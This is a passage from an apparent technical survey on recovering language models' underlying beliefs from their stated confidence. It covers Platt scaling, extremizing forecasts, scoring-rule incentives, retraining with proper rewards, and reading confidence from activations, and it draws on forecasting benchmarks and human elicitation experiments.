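The slope turns the forecasts of 0.97 and 0.60 into 0.998 and 0.67. Both events happened, so both changes improved the score. But slopes of 1.12 and 1.21 would have recovered the 0.98 and 0.62 that the model gave in its reasoning before hedging. A correction aimed at outcomes can therefore go well past the model's original figure. Two chosen examples can't show how large the hedging usually is, and written reasoning is not a direct record of belief.

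Forecasting researchers call this stretching extremizing, and they often apply it to an average of several forecasts. One version averages the log-odds and multiplies the result by a constant d. Forecasts of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 have average log-odds of 0.880, or a probability of 0.707. With d = √3, the probability becomes 0.82.

Alur and colleagues show that this is Platt scaling of a geometric mean, with slope d and no intercept. In the example, the three probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.695, and their complements (0.40, 0.30 and 0.20) have a geometric mean of 0.288. Dividing 0.695 by the sum of the two means gives the same 0.707. Their system instead scales a single forecast from a supervising model, which looks for disagreements among ten initial forecasts and searches for evidence to resolve them.

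The average of several forecasts can be too close to 0.50 even if every forecaster is honest and well calibrated. Suppose two forecasters start at 0.50, see independent pieces of evidence, and each correctly arrive at 0.70. Their average is 0.70, but someone who saw both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds (2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44) and forecast 0.84. Correcting the average takes a slope of 2 in log odds, although neither forecaster hedged. Copies of one model that read similar news have less independent evidence, but a slope above 1 still doesn't prove that any single forecast understated a belief.

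The table shows the Brier scores that Alur and colleagues reported on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that combines questions from prediction markets with questions about data series such as share prices. Without a correction, the score was 0.1140.

| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on ForecastBench | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
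| Extremized average log-odds | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Ordinary linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

They computed the middle column by correcting each forecast using a fit to all the others. Platt scaling did best in every column, and the fixed slope was nearly as good as a fitted one. But some of the improvement may not come from scaling, because 0.1076 is also the score given for the complete system, and the supervising model's work alone had lowered the score to 0.1125.

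The last column shows how much of the improvement remained when the correction was fitted on a different benchmark. Platt scaling kept about half of its improvement, and isotonic regression kept about a seventh. Isotonic regression fits a more flexible curve, so it probably picks up more of the peculiarities of the questions used to fit it.

Stretching a forecast from 0.70 to 0.81 lowers the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. Yuan and colleagues found that the slope of √3 made GPT-5.1's forecasts worse, so it does not work for every language model.

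### Different sources, different corrections

Even within one benchmark, a single line may be too simple. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a forecaster first tested in April 2026 on 400 ForecastBench questions from nine sources. It tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, which supplied questions about temperatures. Murphy therefore added an offset δ for each source to the Platt formula:

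log-odds of the corrected probability = a × log-odds of the report + b + δ

All the sources share a and b. A penalty on the squared offsets keeps each offset small unless the outcomes strongly support a larger value. With a slope of 1 and a shared intercept of 0, an offset of −0.5 would lower a forecast of 0.80 to 0.71, and an offset of +0.5 would raise it to 0.87. If two sources needed these opposite corrections, a single line fitted to both might leave the forecasts almost unchanged.

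In Murphy's reported setup, a simple statistical tool produced the DBnomics forecasts, not the language model. The contrast with Polymarket is therefore a reason not to fit one correction to forecasts made in different ways, rather than evidence that the same model was biased in opposite directions.

A shared line can also make good forecasts worse on questions from a source where almost every answer is no. Some ForecastBench questions ask whether a vaccine for a particular disease will exist by a date in the near future. If overconfidence elsewhere led to a shared slope of 0.7, a sensible forecast of 0.001 would become 0.008. An offset for that source can bring the forecast back down.

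In the April tests, using one line for all sources lowered the score of a simple version without search tools by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, while using source offsets raised it by 3.5 points. These figures call for caution because the score was based on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The data used to fit the correction could also include forecasts for the same question at other dates, which Murphy acknowledges may make the results optimistic. A later version of the paper, which uses a score based on squared error, finds no clear overall gain from recalibrating forecasts made with Gemini-3.1-Pro.

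A correction can fail when the model or prompt changes, just as it can when the topic changes. Mixtral and Claude 3 Sonnet needed opposite corrections on the same film reviews, so either model's correction would have made the other's probabilities worse. The models Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested gave lower confidences when the prompt presented an option as the user's answer. A correction fitted to the higher confidences would probably reduce the lower ones too much.

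The clearest danger is applying a correction fitted on quizzes to forecasts. A slope of 0.5 on the log-odds might suit a model that is overconfident about trivia. The same slope would lower a hedged forecast of 0.70 to 0.60, even if such events happen 81% of the time.

Transfer does sometimes work. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied confidence expressed in words such as "probably". Five open models answered questions from MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and three language models rated how confident each answer sounded. The researchers then fitted a Platt correction on part of one test and had a model reword the answers to match the corrected confidence. The table shows the average reduction in calibration error.

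| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 38% | 21% | 12% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 22% | 43% | 35% |
| TruthfulQA | 22% | 47% | 40% |

Every correction helped on every test, and the one fitted on TruthfulQA worked better on SQuAD 2.0 than the one fitted on SQuAD 2.0 itself. Yeh and colleagues explain that a correction can transfer if the errors on both tests go in the same direction. A correction from a test with a stronger bias may do better than one fitted on the same test if the bias there is weak. The result shows that a correction can still help when the topic changes, but it may not carry over to stated confidence, because the models never stated a number in this experiment.

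### Why a success rate is not a belief

Recalibration estimates how often a model is right when it states particular odds, on questions like those used for fitting. That frequency doesn't determine the model's underlying probability, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose training multiplies the log-odds of a model's belief by u to produce its report. Suppose also that the log-odds of its success rate are v times those of its belief. If v is 1, the beliefs are calibrated. Dividing one relation by the other gives

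log-odds of the success rate = (v/u) × log-odds of the report

Known outcomes reveal the ratio v/u, but not v or u separately. Take a model whose reports of 0.90 are right 75% of the time. The fitted slope is 0.5, since the odds fall from 9 to 3, the square root of 9. At least three histories lead to this result:

| What happened | Belief | Report | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training exaggerated a sound belief (u = 2, v = 1) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
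| The model honestly reported a mistaken belief (u = 1, v = 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Training greatly exaggerated a belief that was too cautious (u = 4, v = 2) | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Platt scaling returns 0.75 in all three cases. It recovers the belief in the first, removes a sincere error in the second and overshoots the belief in the third. A million more outcomes would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show which case is true. The identifying assumption is that the beliefs are calibrated. We can't test it with outcomes, because every combination with the same ratio fits them equally well.

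The same ambiguity affects forecasts. A fitted slope of √3 could mean that training taught a model to hedge its stated odds, or that the model gave too little weight to its evidence and reported the resulting odds accurately.

### When the success rate is what matters

Many users have no reason to recover the model's belief. Take the earlier model that believed its answer with probability 0.90, reported 0.95 and was right 60% of the time. Suppose checking the answer costs $1 and acting on a wrong answer costs $5. A user who recovered the belief perfectly would expect to lose 0.10 × $5 = $0.50 by not checking, and would wrongly skip the check. Recalibration would replace the reported 0.95 with 0.60, the rate at which the model was actually right. The expected loss from not checking would then be 0.40 × $5 = $2, so the user would check.

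However, if the model is about to act on its belief of 0.90, lowering 0.95 to 0.60 would mislead anyone trying to predict what it will do.

Users who want the best available forecast can go further and use outcomes to combine the model's report with other information. Tiwari and colleagues start with an outside forecast, such as a market price, and move it part of the way towards the model's:

combined forecast = outside forecast + λ × (model's forecast − outside forecast)

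If the market's probability is 0.70 and the model's stated probability is 0.55, a λ of 0.2 gives a combined forecast of 0.67. The best λ depends on whether the model's probabilities tend to differ from the market's in the direction that corrects the market's errors. If they usually differ in the wrong direction, the best λ is negative. A λ of −0.2 would give a combined forecast of 0.73, which is not an estimate of what the model believes.

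Tiwari and colleagues tested four open models without search tools, and the models forecast poorly on their own. The best one's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the recalibrated outside forecasts. But combining all the forecasts, with weights fitted to known outcomes, improved on those outside forecasts by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). A model's stated odds can therefore be useful even if they are inaccurate and don't faithfully report a belief.

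### Crowded reports

Recalibration can't undo saturation, because it corrects identical reports in the same way. Reports that are close together but not identical are easier to handle. Zellinger and Thomson (2024), in *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, found that the probabilities a model gave to its chosen words clustered near 1, and that logistic regression on these raw values worked badly. They replaced each probability p with −ln(1 − p), which turns 0.99 and 0.999 into 4.6 and 6.9. With 50 labelled exam questions, this reduced the smallest Llama 3 model's calibration error from 0.111 to 0.066. Log-odds spread out high probabilities in almost the same way, so the Platt formula given earlier already has most of this advantage.

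Reports of 100% cause another problem, because their log-odds are infinite. Tiwari and colleagues limit probabilities to at most 0.999999 before taking log-odds. With a slope of 0.5, a report of 100% would become 99.9% under that limit, but 97% under a limit of 0.999. The choice of limit can therefore affect the correction for a model that often claims certainty. Isotonic regression avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the reports.

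### Too few outcomes, or none

Small samples make corrections unreliable. If 30 of 50 answers given 90% confidence are right, the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 46% to 74%. At the same 60% accuracy, the interval is roughly 52% to 68% with 150 answers and 57% to 63% with 1,000. Platt scaling uses all the reports to fit two numbers, so it needs less data than a separate estimate for each confidence level. However, dividing the data by model, prompt and topic soon leaves small groups.

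Tiwari and colleagues deal with this by making no correction until 150 outcomes are known. After that, they mix weights fitted to a single source of questions with weights fitted to all sources. If n outcomes are known for the source, its own weights make up n/(n + 50) of the mixture, which is 17% with 10 outcomes, 50% with 50 and 90% with 450. Each forecast uses only outcomes known before its date, as it would in practice. The fixed slope of √3 needs no outcomes from the model, but it relies entirely on the assumption that the slope suits that model.

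The earliest outcomes can also be misleading. ForecastBench includes a few questions that resolve as soon as an event happens but otherwise stay open until a distant deadline. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening by 2050. If three happen in the first two years, only those three questions will have resolved, all as yes. A correction fitted to them would wrongly push the 20% forecasts towards 100%. Using only questions whose deadlines have passed avoids this bias, but it leaves mostly short-range questions for correcting long-range forecasts.

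Some questions will never have a known outcome, such as what would have happened if a government had chosen a different policy. A correction fitted to questions with known outcomes can still be used to adjust the model's stated odds on these questions, but this assumes that the odds are wrong in the same way on both.

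## Can the incentive itself be measured and subtracted?

Comparing stated odds with known outcomes can't show whether an error comes from a distorted report or a mistaken belief, so researchers must measure the distortion separately to recover the belief. They could ask the model about events of known probability, compare it with an earlier version of itself, or change the incentive and see how its stated odds change. These methods don't assume that the model's beliefs are calibrated, but each needs its own identifying assumption instead.

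### Questions with known probabilities

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of drawing a red ball from an urn with 70 red and 30 blue balls. The prompt contains everything relevant, so the model's belief should be 70%, and the extra ten points come from how it reports. A researcher could vary the number of red balls, plot the stated probability against the true one, and use the curve to convert stated probabilities to beliefs. If the same model stated 80% confidence in an answer about history, the curve would give a belief of 70%.

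Economists have used this method on people. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) explain in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* that proper scoring rules, as traditionally used, elicit honest reports only from people who maximise their expected reward. In their experiment, a report of r percent earned 10,000 − (100 − r)² points if a statement was true and 10,000 − r² points if it was false. Someone who believes a statement is 80% likely and says so gets 9,600 points if it is true and 3,600 if it is false. Saying 70% instead gives 9,100 or 5,100. This lowers the expected score from 8,400 to 8,300 but raises the worse result by 1,500, which a cautious person may prefer.

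Offerman and colleagues' *Appendix D. Experimental Instructions* describes an experiment in which participants first judged 100 statements about shares. For each one, they saw a graph of a real share price from January to June and gave the probability that the price was in a marked range on 31 December. They then judged 20 statements about a roll of two ten-sided dice, such as that the result would be between 1 and 25. Both parts used the same screen and the same table of points, so the researchers could measure each person's distortion in the dice judgments and remove it from the share judgments.

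One group was paid for a single statement chosen at random, and another for the total over all 120. Participants in both groups could earn at most €20. Spreading the money over many small bets leaves less risk to avoid, so in theory it should weaken the distortion. A further group was paid the same way as the second, but the instructions asked for a "number" instead of a "probability judgment".

Offerman and colleagues concluded that the correction was feasible. Their results with dice also showed that it was needed. The 93 participants reported exactly 50% for 15.3% of the dice statements, but 50% was the correct probability for only 5% of them.

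### Reading the curve backwards

An earlier experiment shows the inversion in detail. In *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) gave participants nine sets of 21 gambles. Each gamble paid what one report would have earned under the scoring rule, but a die with known probabilities decided the outcome. A participant's choices therefore showed what they would report for each known probability.

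One participant's choices corresponded to a report of 62.5% when the true probability was 60%, and 77.5% when it was 70%. A report of 70% is halfway between those reports, so the correction turned it into 65%. For true probabilities from 90% to 100%, the participant's choices all corresponded to a report of 100%. That report could therefore mean any belief in the range, and Sonnemans and Offerman used the midpoint, 95%. They excluded three of the 21 participants because their reports sometimes fell as the true probability rose, so one report could match several separate beliefs.

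The participants' main task was to judge whether a coin was fair or false. Each kind was equally likely at the start, and a false coin repeated its previous result 70% of the time. After seeing 20 tosses, participants put the probability of a false coin at 60.8% on average. The correction lowered this to 60.3%, while the average calculated from the laws of probability was 45.9%.

So the reports were close to the participants' beliefs, but the beliefs were wrong. Recalibration on enough coins would have lowered the average to about 46%, which is a better forecast but not what the participants thought. Outcomes alone can't show whether an error comes from the belief or the report, but the researchers could tell by using dice, because they knew what a participant should believe about them.

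The method still can't undo saturation, where people give the same report for a range of beliefs. In *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011) explain why this might happen at 50%. A 50% report earns the same number of points whether the statement is true or false, so people who give extra weight to the worse result may prefer it even when they think the statement is 55% likely. No curve can then separate 50% from 55%, although Kothiyal and colleagues note that this problem was not prominent in the 2009 experiment.

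Their solution is to change the scoring rule so that the same outcome always earns more points, for example by adding 10,000 points whenever the statement is true. The extra points don't depend on the report, so the honest report still has the highest expected score, but a report of 50% no longer removes all risk. The same principle may apply to language models, where it could be easier to prevent reports from clustering than to separate them afterwards.

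### From dice to knowledge

For language models, the method requires the same distortion to affect answers about urns and answers to knowledge questions. There is good reason to doubt this, because a model can work out an urn's probability from the prompt and copy it into the answer, but it has no such figure for a half-remembered fact. So a perfect result on urns would not show that confidence in remembered facts is undistorted, just as Potash's near-perfect totals from supplied records don't show that models would be coherent when answering from memory.

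The incentive may also apply only to the model's own answers. The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested gave higher scores to answers stated with high confidence, but they may not give higher scores to high probabilities for red balls.

People show a similar difference. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* describes experiments in which participants could bet on their own performance or on a random draw with a known chance of winning. The chance at which someone is indifferent between the bets should equal their belief about their performance. But many people like to bet on themselves, and this raised their reported beliefs about themselves to 18% above their true beliefs. At least 68% of their apparent overconfidence was deliberate over-reporting. A curve measured only with dice would not include the effect of this motive, because dice involve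 no judgment about oneself.

A researcher could make the urn question more like a knowledge question by asking the model to guess the colour and state its confidence in the guess. If the urn has 70 red balls out of 100 and the model answers "red", the correct confidence is still 70%. This would test whether the model states a different number when it is rating its own answer, but the model could still copy the figure from the prompt.

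### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Another approach is to infer the incentive from what training changed. Let π₀(c) be the probability that the starting model writes confidence c after a particular answer, and π(c) the probability after reward training. Many developers reward the model while penalising it for moving away from the starting version. In the standard form, training maximises

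Σ π(c)R(c) − β Σ π(c) ln[π(c)/π₀(c)]

where R(c) is the expected reward for writing c, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one confidence value to another must not change the total. This requires R(c) − β ln[π(c)/π₀(c)] to be the same for every c, which gives

π(c) ∝ π₀(c) · exp(R(c)/β)

Training therefore multiplies the probability of each confidence value by a factor that depends on its reward. Guo and colleagues approximate a single training step with the same formula, using a step size in place of 1/β.

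Now compare two confidence values, c₁ and c₂. Let Δ be the change that training made to ln[π(c₁)/π(c₂)], the logarithm of their relative probability. The formula gives

βΔ = R(c₁) − R(c₂)

For a Brier reward on an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is 2pc − c² − p. Substituting this and solving for p gives

p = (c₁ + c₂)/2 + βΔ / [2(c₁ − c₂)]

Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write 0.9 and 0.7, but the trained model writes 0.9 0.45 times as often as 0.7. Then Δ = ln 0.45 ≈ −0.8. With β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.8 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.6. If training had not changed the ratio, the formula would give 0.8, because 0.9 and 0.7 earn the same expected reward when the answer is right 80% of the time.

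This calculation can use information that no longer appears in the report. A reader who sees only that the model wrote 0.7 can't tell whether p is 0.6 or 0.7, but the change in the probabilities shows which it is.

The result depends heavily on β. If β were 0.05, the same change would mean that p is 0.7. A third confidence value can solve this problem. If the relative probability of 0.7 and 0.5 did not change, p must be 0.6, the midpoint, whatever β is. The change in the relative probability of 0.9 and 0.7 then implies that β is 0.1. Using three values can also compensate for incomplete training if every change is the same fraction of its final size, because the calculation treats the shortfall as a larger β.

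### What the comparison cannot separate

An unknown bonus for high confidence is harder to correct for. If the reward includes an extra b·c, the formula returns p + b/2, just as the best report did. With a bonus of 0.2, the result of 0.6 would mean p is only 0.5. Using more confidence values doesn't help, because a bonus of 0.2 changes their relative rewards in the same way as raising p by 0.1.

Questions with known probabilities could reveal the bonus if the same bonus applies to them. The other options of a multiple-choice question could also reveal it if training applied the same reward to each option. The additive margin method would then work on these estimates as it does on stated confidence.

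In practice, a developer may use several rewards in turn, and outsiders rarely have both versions of a commercial model. Some training also has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses an objective that limits the size of each update but has no such penalty, and therefore no β. A model that fully optimized this objective would always write the confidence with the highest reward, so there would be no ratios from which to calculate p.

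The formula can also indicate an incentive where none exists. Δ should be zero under right-or-wrong grading, but in Damani and colleagues' experiment, this grading raised stated confidence to nearly 100%. A researcher applying the formula would wrongly conclude that the developer had rewarded high confidence.

The grader decides the reward by checking the answer, so even under ideal conditions p is the success rate on training questions that the model can't tell apart, rather than the starting model's belief. If a reward model judges the answers instead, p reflects how often it accepts them.

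Comparing the trained model with the starting model measures the incentive, because β ln[π(c)/π₀(c)] equals R(c) apart from a constant. Subtracting that incentive from the trained model's log-probabilities gives back π₀, the starting model's reports. Anyone with the starting model can get those reports by asking it. They are closer to the belief only if the starting model reported honestly, which is the method's identifying assumption.

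A base model has had no reward training, but it may imitate the way people write about their confidence, or state no confidence at all, as Cacioli found with the Llama 3 base model. A later version's stated confidences may already be clustered at a few values, as they were in Fan and colleagues' starting model, which had been through post-training before their own training began.

### Stating a scoring rule in the prompt

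Changing the prompt takes much less compute than retraining. A researcher could tell the model that a Brier score will determine its reward, in the hope that it will report its belief. For this to work, the model must respond to the stated rule, and the rule must replace the incentive from training instead of adding to it.

Varying the scoring rule tests whether the model responds to the change, but not whether the trained incentive is gone. Suppose the model's belief is 0.80 and training adds 0.75 to the log-odds it states, so it reports 0.89. The researcher then announces that penalties on right answers will count double in one test and half in another, which should double and halve the odds of the best report. If the model responds perfectly but keeps its trained habit, it reports 0.94 and 0.81. A model with a belief of 0.89 and no trained habit would give the same three reports.

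Experiments on people also show that explaining a proper rule can make reports less honest. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) told students the probability that a red urn had been selected and then asked them for that probability. A student who reported q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. Because the prize was fixed, even a cautious student did best by reporting honestly.

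When the screen displayed these chances, 41.5% of reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants were right every time. When the true probability was not 50%, most reports were wrong, and the errors tended towards 50%. If the true probability of red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. A report of 70% changes these chances to 91% and 51%. A participant may notice that this adds 15 points if the urn is blue and loses only five if it is red, without allowing for red being four times as likely.

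Participants were most honest when Danz and colleagues withheld the numbers and said only that the payment rule rewarded accurate guesses. In another group, participants learned the numbers gradually from feedback, and their reports became less honest over time. This is strong evidence that the incentive information itself caused the errors. Language models may not respond the same way, but the result is a reason to compare any detailed scoring instruction with a simple request for an honest estimate, using questions whose probabilities are known.

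Paying people by a scoring rule may not improve their judgments either. In a second experiment, Sonnemans and Offerman asked participants to estimate how much of a wheel of fortune was blue. They found no significant difference in effort or accuracy between participants paid a flat fee and those paid by a scoring rule.

A prompt could also ask the model to make a choice instead of giving a number. The options could be to win a prize if its answer is right or to win the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn is red. If the model prefers its own answer when 70 of the 100 balls are red but prefers the urn when 80 are red, its choices imply that it thinks its answer has a probability between 0.70 and 0.80 of being right. This avoids the confidence format that training may have rewarded. But a model has no obvious use for the prize, and it might favour its own answers for reasons other than how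 likely they are to be right, as people do.

### Retraining with a proper scoring rule

Retraining changes the incentive more directly. Damani and colleagues added a Brier reward to right-or-wrong grading. Later methods use similar rewards but adjust the model differently.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, replace the reward with a loss, a penalty that training reduces directly. The model first answers a question. The method then takes the model's probability qᵢ of writing each whole percentage i from 0 to 100 and calculates

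Σ qᵢ(y − i/100)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the average Brier penalty over every confidence the model could have written. As with the ordinary Brier score, the best policy is always to write the percentage closest to the answer's chance of being right.

Li and colleagues trained three open models on HotpotQA and then tested them on that dataset and four others. The table shows their calibration errors.

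| Model | HotpotQA: before → after | Average of five tests: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.277 → 0.108 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.439 → 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.378 → 0.287 |

All three models improved, but Qwen2.5-7B remained badly miscalibrated even on the kind of question used for training. The loss and the dataset were the same for each model, so we cannot conclude that a model's reports are honest or calibrated just because its developer used a proper scoring rule.

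Retraining with Guo and colleagues' proper reward produced a calibration error of 0.036 across five tests of factual knowledge, compared with 0.166 to 0.185 for temperature scaling. The difference was larger for wrong answers, 88.5% of which had a stated confidence above 0.5 before any correction. Temperature scaling reduced this share to between 53% and 69%, and retraining reduced it to 3.2%. Retraining can also assign different confidences to answers that previously had the same one, which a formula applied to the stated confidence cannot do.

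Fan and colleagues stopped asking the model to write a number. They reserved two words in its vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and used their relative probability:

c = π(high) / [π(high) + π(low)]

This value can be anything between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly instead of relying on the model to sample different numbers. On mathematics questions, it offered 372 usable thresholds to a user who wants to accept only answers above some confidence level, compared with 15 for a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward.

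It also generalised better. After training on programming problems, the model had a calibration error of 0.117 on mathematics, compared with 0.170 with Damani and colleagues' reward and 0.335 with right-or-wrong grading.

However, even perfect training would not make c equal to the chance that a particular answer is right. To reduce noise, Fan and colleagues trained c towards a mixture of the answer's own result and the average result of eight attempts at the question, including that one. Suppose the model gets a question right in 40% of attempts, but its reasoning on one attempt gives that answer an 80% chance of being right. If both parts of the mixture have equal weight, the best value of c for that answer is 0.5625 × 0.80 + 0.4375 × 0.40 = 0.625.

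### Uncovering a belief or creating one

Training with a proper scoring rule adjusts the model until its reports match the grader's results, whatever the model believes. Suppose a model believes certain answers with probability 0.9, and 90% of them are right, but a faulty grader accepts only two thirds of the right answers and no wrong ones. The model then scores highest by reporting 0.60. Training that reached this optimum would make the report inaccurate even though the original belief was accurate, and might change the belief too. Even with a perfect grader, the trained report equals the original belief only if that belief was already calibrated.

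*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats calibration as training a model's description of itself to match its behaviour. Here the behaviour is how often the model is right, which may differ from any estimate it held beforehand.

Some evidence nevertheless suggests that retraining uses information the model already had. Fan and colleagues compared the confidence models wrote to the probability-weighted average of all the digits they could have written. The table shows the chance that a right answer to a mathematics question had higher confidence than a wrong one.

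| Model | Written number | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, Qwen3-8B | 0.644 | 0.765 |
| After right-or-wrong training | 0.775 | 0.864 |
| After training with Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.831 | 0.852 |

The weighted average improved the starting model's ranking of answers without retraining, so some of the information was already in its digit probabilities. After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, the written number contained nearly all the information in the average. But when Fan and colleagues used the average on the starting model, calibration error fell only from 0.472 to 0.442, so the resulting confidence values were still poorly calibrated.

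Guo and colleagues found that retraining their model mainly altered the probabilities of the confidence digits and had little effect on the words of the reasoning. Activation patterns at those digits also stayed very similar to the original model's in every layer. They conclude that training sharpened a signal that was already present, but caution that this doesn't prove the stated confidence is the true probability of being right.

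It also doesn't prove that the signal was a belief with a particular value. Suppose a model can already distinguish two kinds of answer, which are right 80% and 40% of the time. Proper training will teach it to attach 0.80 to one and 0.40 to the other, whether it previously believed 0.95 and 0.70 or had no numerical estimate at all, because those numbers come from the grader.

Li and colleagues found that training on percentages also improved the ranking when their models expressed confidence as "high", "medium" or "low". The models had therefore learned more than which digits to write. They may have gained better access to an existing belief, or they may have learned a new estimate that they can express in several ways.

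Retraining the model only on questions about urns and dice, where the right report is known, would avoid teaching it success rates, because no knowledge question would be graded. If honest reporting carried over to knowledge questions, the new reports could reveal the model's beliefs, including mistaken ones. This again assumes that the model treats the two kinds of question alike, and it might instead learn just to copy probabilities from the prompt.

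### Planting a known distortion

The best test of such a method is to create a distortion of known size and try to remove it. Caplin and colleagues did this for image classifiers in an X-ray experiment, but they already knew the size of the distortion when they corrected for it. They also compared the corrected probabilities with outcomes rather than with what an undistorted network would have reported.

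A researcher could train two copies of a language model on the same questions, one with a Brier reward and the other with the same reward plus a bonus for high confidence. Someone who didn't know the size of the bonus would then try to recover the first copy's reports from the second's. Comparing against a copy trained without the bonus matters because a distorting reward can change what a model learns as well as how it reports, as Autor and colleagues found with their X-ray classifiers.

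The most informative questions would be those that the copy without the bonus gets confidently wrong. Suppose it states 0.90 for a group of answers that are right 60% of the time, and the copy with the bonus states 0.98. Correcting 0.98 to 0.90 removes the planted distortion, while correcting it to 0.60 would give a better Brier score but also remove the model's own mistake.

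## Is there one belief inside the model, and can it be read directly?

Someone who can see a model's output probabilities or internal activations could try to read its belief directly instead of correcting its stated odds. They would first have to decide which number to read. The table lists five numbers that could represent how strongly a model believes that its answer, "Canberra", is right.

| Candidate | How a researcher gets it | What else can change it |
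|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | Reads the probability of writing "Canberra" after the question | Other wordings of the same answer |
| Frequency over repeated samples | Asks 100 times and counts the answers that mean Canberra | The sampling settings |
| Probability of "Yes" | Asks whether "Canberra" is right and compares "Yes" with "No" | The wording of the question, including its mention of the answer |
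| Probe output | Applies a fitted formula to the internal activations | What the researcher fitted the formula to predict |
| Odds implied by choices | Offers bets, or the option of not answering | How much the model values winning and avoiding errors |

The first two are closely related, because an answer's frequency over many samples approaches the total generation probability of all its wordings. But the frequency also depends on the sampling temperature, which the user sets. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1, it writes the first 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 67% of the time at a temperature of 2. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) suggest using a temperature of 1 and sampling from all possible words, since this reproduces the probabilities the model learned. Even then,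 they find no established reason why the frequency should equal the model's degree of belief.

Inferring a model's belief from the probability it gives to "Yes" requires a rule for handling the other words it might write. Suppose a model gives 0.45 to "Yes", 0.15 to "Sure", 0.20 to "No", 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.08 to irrelevant words. Counting only "Yes" gives 0.45, and counting "Yes" and "Sure" gives 0.60. Dividing 0.60 by the total for "Yes", "Sure" and "No" gives 0.75. Keeling and Street reject all three rules. Each ignores "Probably", which also expresses a degree of belief, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of writing "Probably" with a 60% chance of a plain yes.

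### How well the candidates agree

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also compared generation probability with the probability of "Yes" in their test of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions. The answer the model was most likely to generate was also the one it rated most likely to be right on only 592 questions. On the other 408, the answer the model appears to believe depends on which measure is used. Some of these differences may be near-ties, since the model often gave several answers a "Yes" probability close to 1.

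Stated confidence and generation probability also differ. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured both for four models on factual questions with four options. The two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so each could explain at most about 16% of the variation in the other.

They then fitted probes to the activations of one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, just before it answered. The probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in the confidence calculated from generation probabilities. Much of the variation they explained in each measure was independent of the other measure. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures are partial readings of a richer internal state. If so, the model may not contain a single number that corresponds to "the belief".

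How well generation probabilities predict correctness varies widely. In the same study, GPT-4o's right answers had a higher probability than its wrong ones about 90% of the time. But *Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.035, statistically indistinguishable from zero, between token probability and correctness in 2,000 samples from the base model Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics problems. The probability of a word in a worked solution may mostly reflect how predictable the wording is, so this result doesn't show that the model had no information about its own accuracy.

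Sample frequencies can mislead too, especially when researchers count only the right answers. Suppose a model gets a question wrong ten times out of ten. It might give the same wrong answer every time, which suggests a firm false belief, or ten different answers, which suggests guessing. *From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) proposed a score that also uses the spread of the wrong answers. It gives the repeated answer 0.25 and the ten different answers 0.

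Training Llama-3-8B to state this score gave a calibration error of 0.075, against 0.102 when the target was the share of right answers. But 0.25 is a poor measure of a firm false belief, because it comes from a weight the researchers chose, and a model that repeats the same wrong answer ten times may be nearly certain of it.

### Probes for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for two quantities in the activations of three open models with seven or eight billion parameters: how often the model would answer a question correctly, and the confidence it would state. For the first, the prompt asked only for a solution. For the second, it asked how likely the model was to solve the problem but told it not to try.

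They had the model answer each question 50 times and measured accuracy as the fraction it got right. They then fitted a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, to predict this fraction from the activations just before the model began to answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with binned accuracy. The activations therefore carried information about the model's likely success even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

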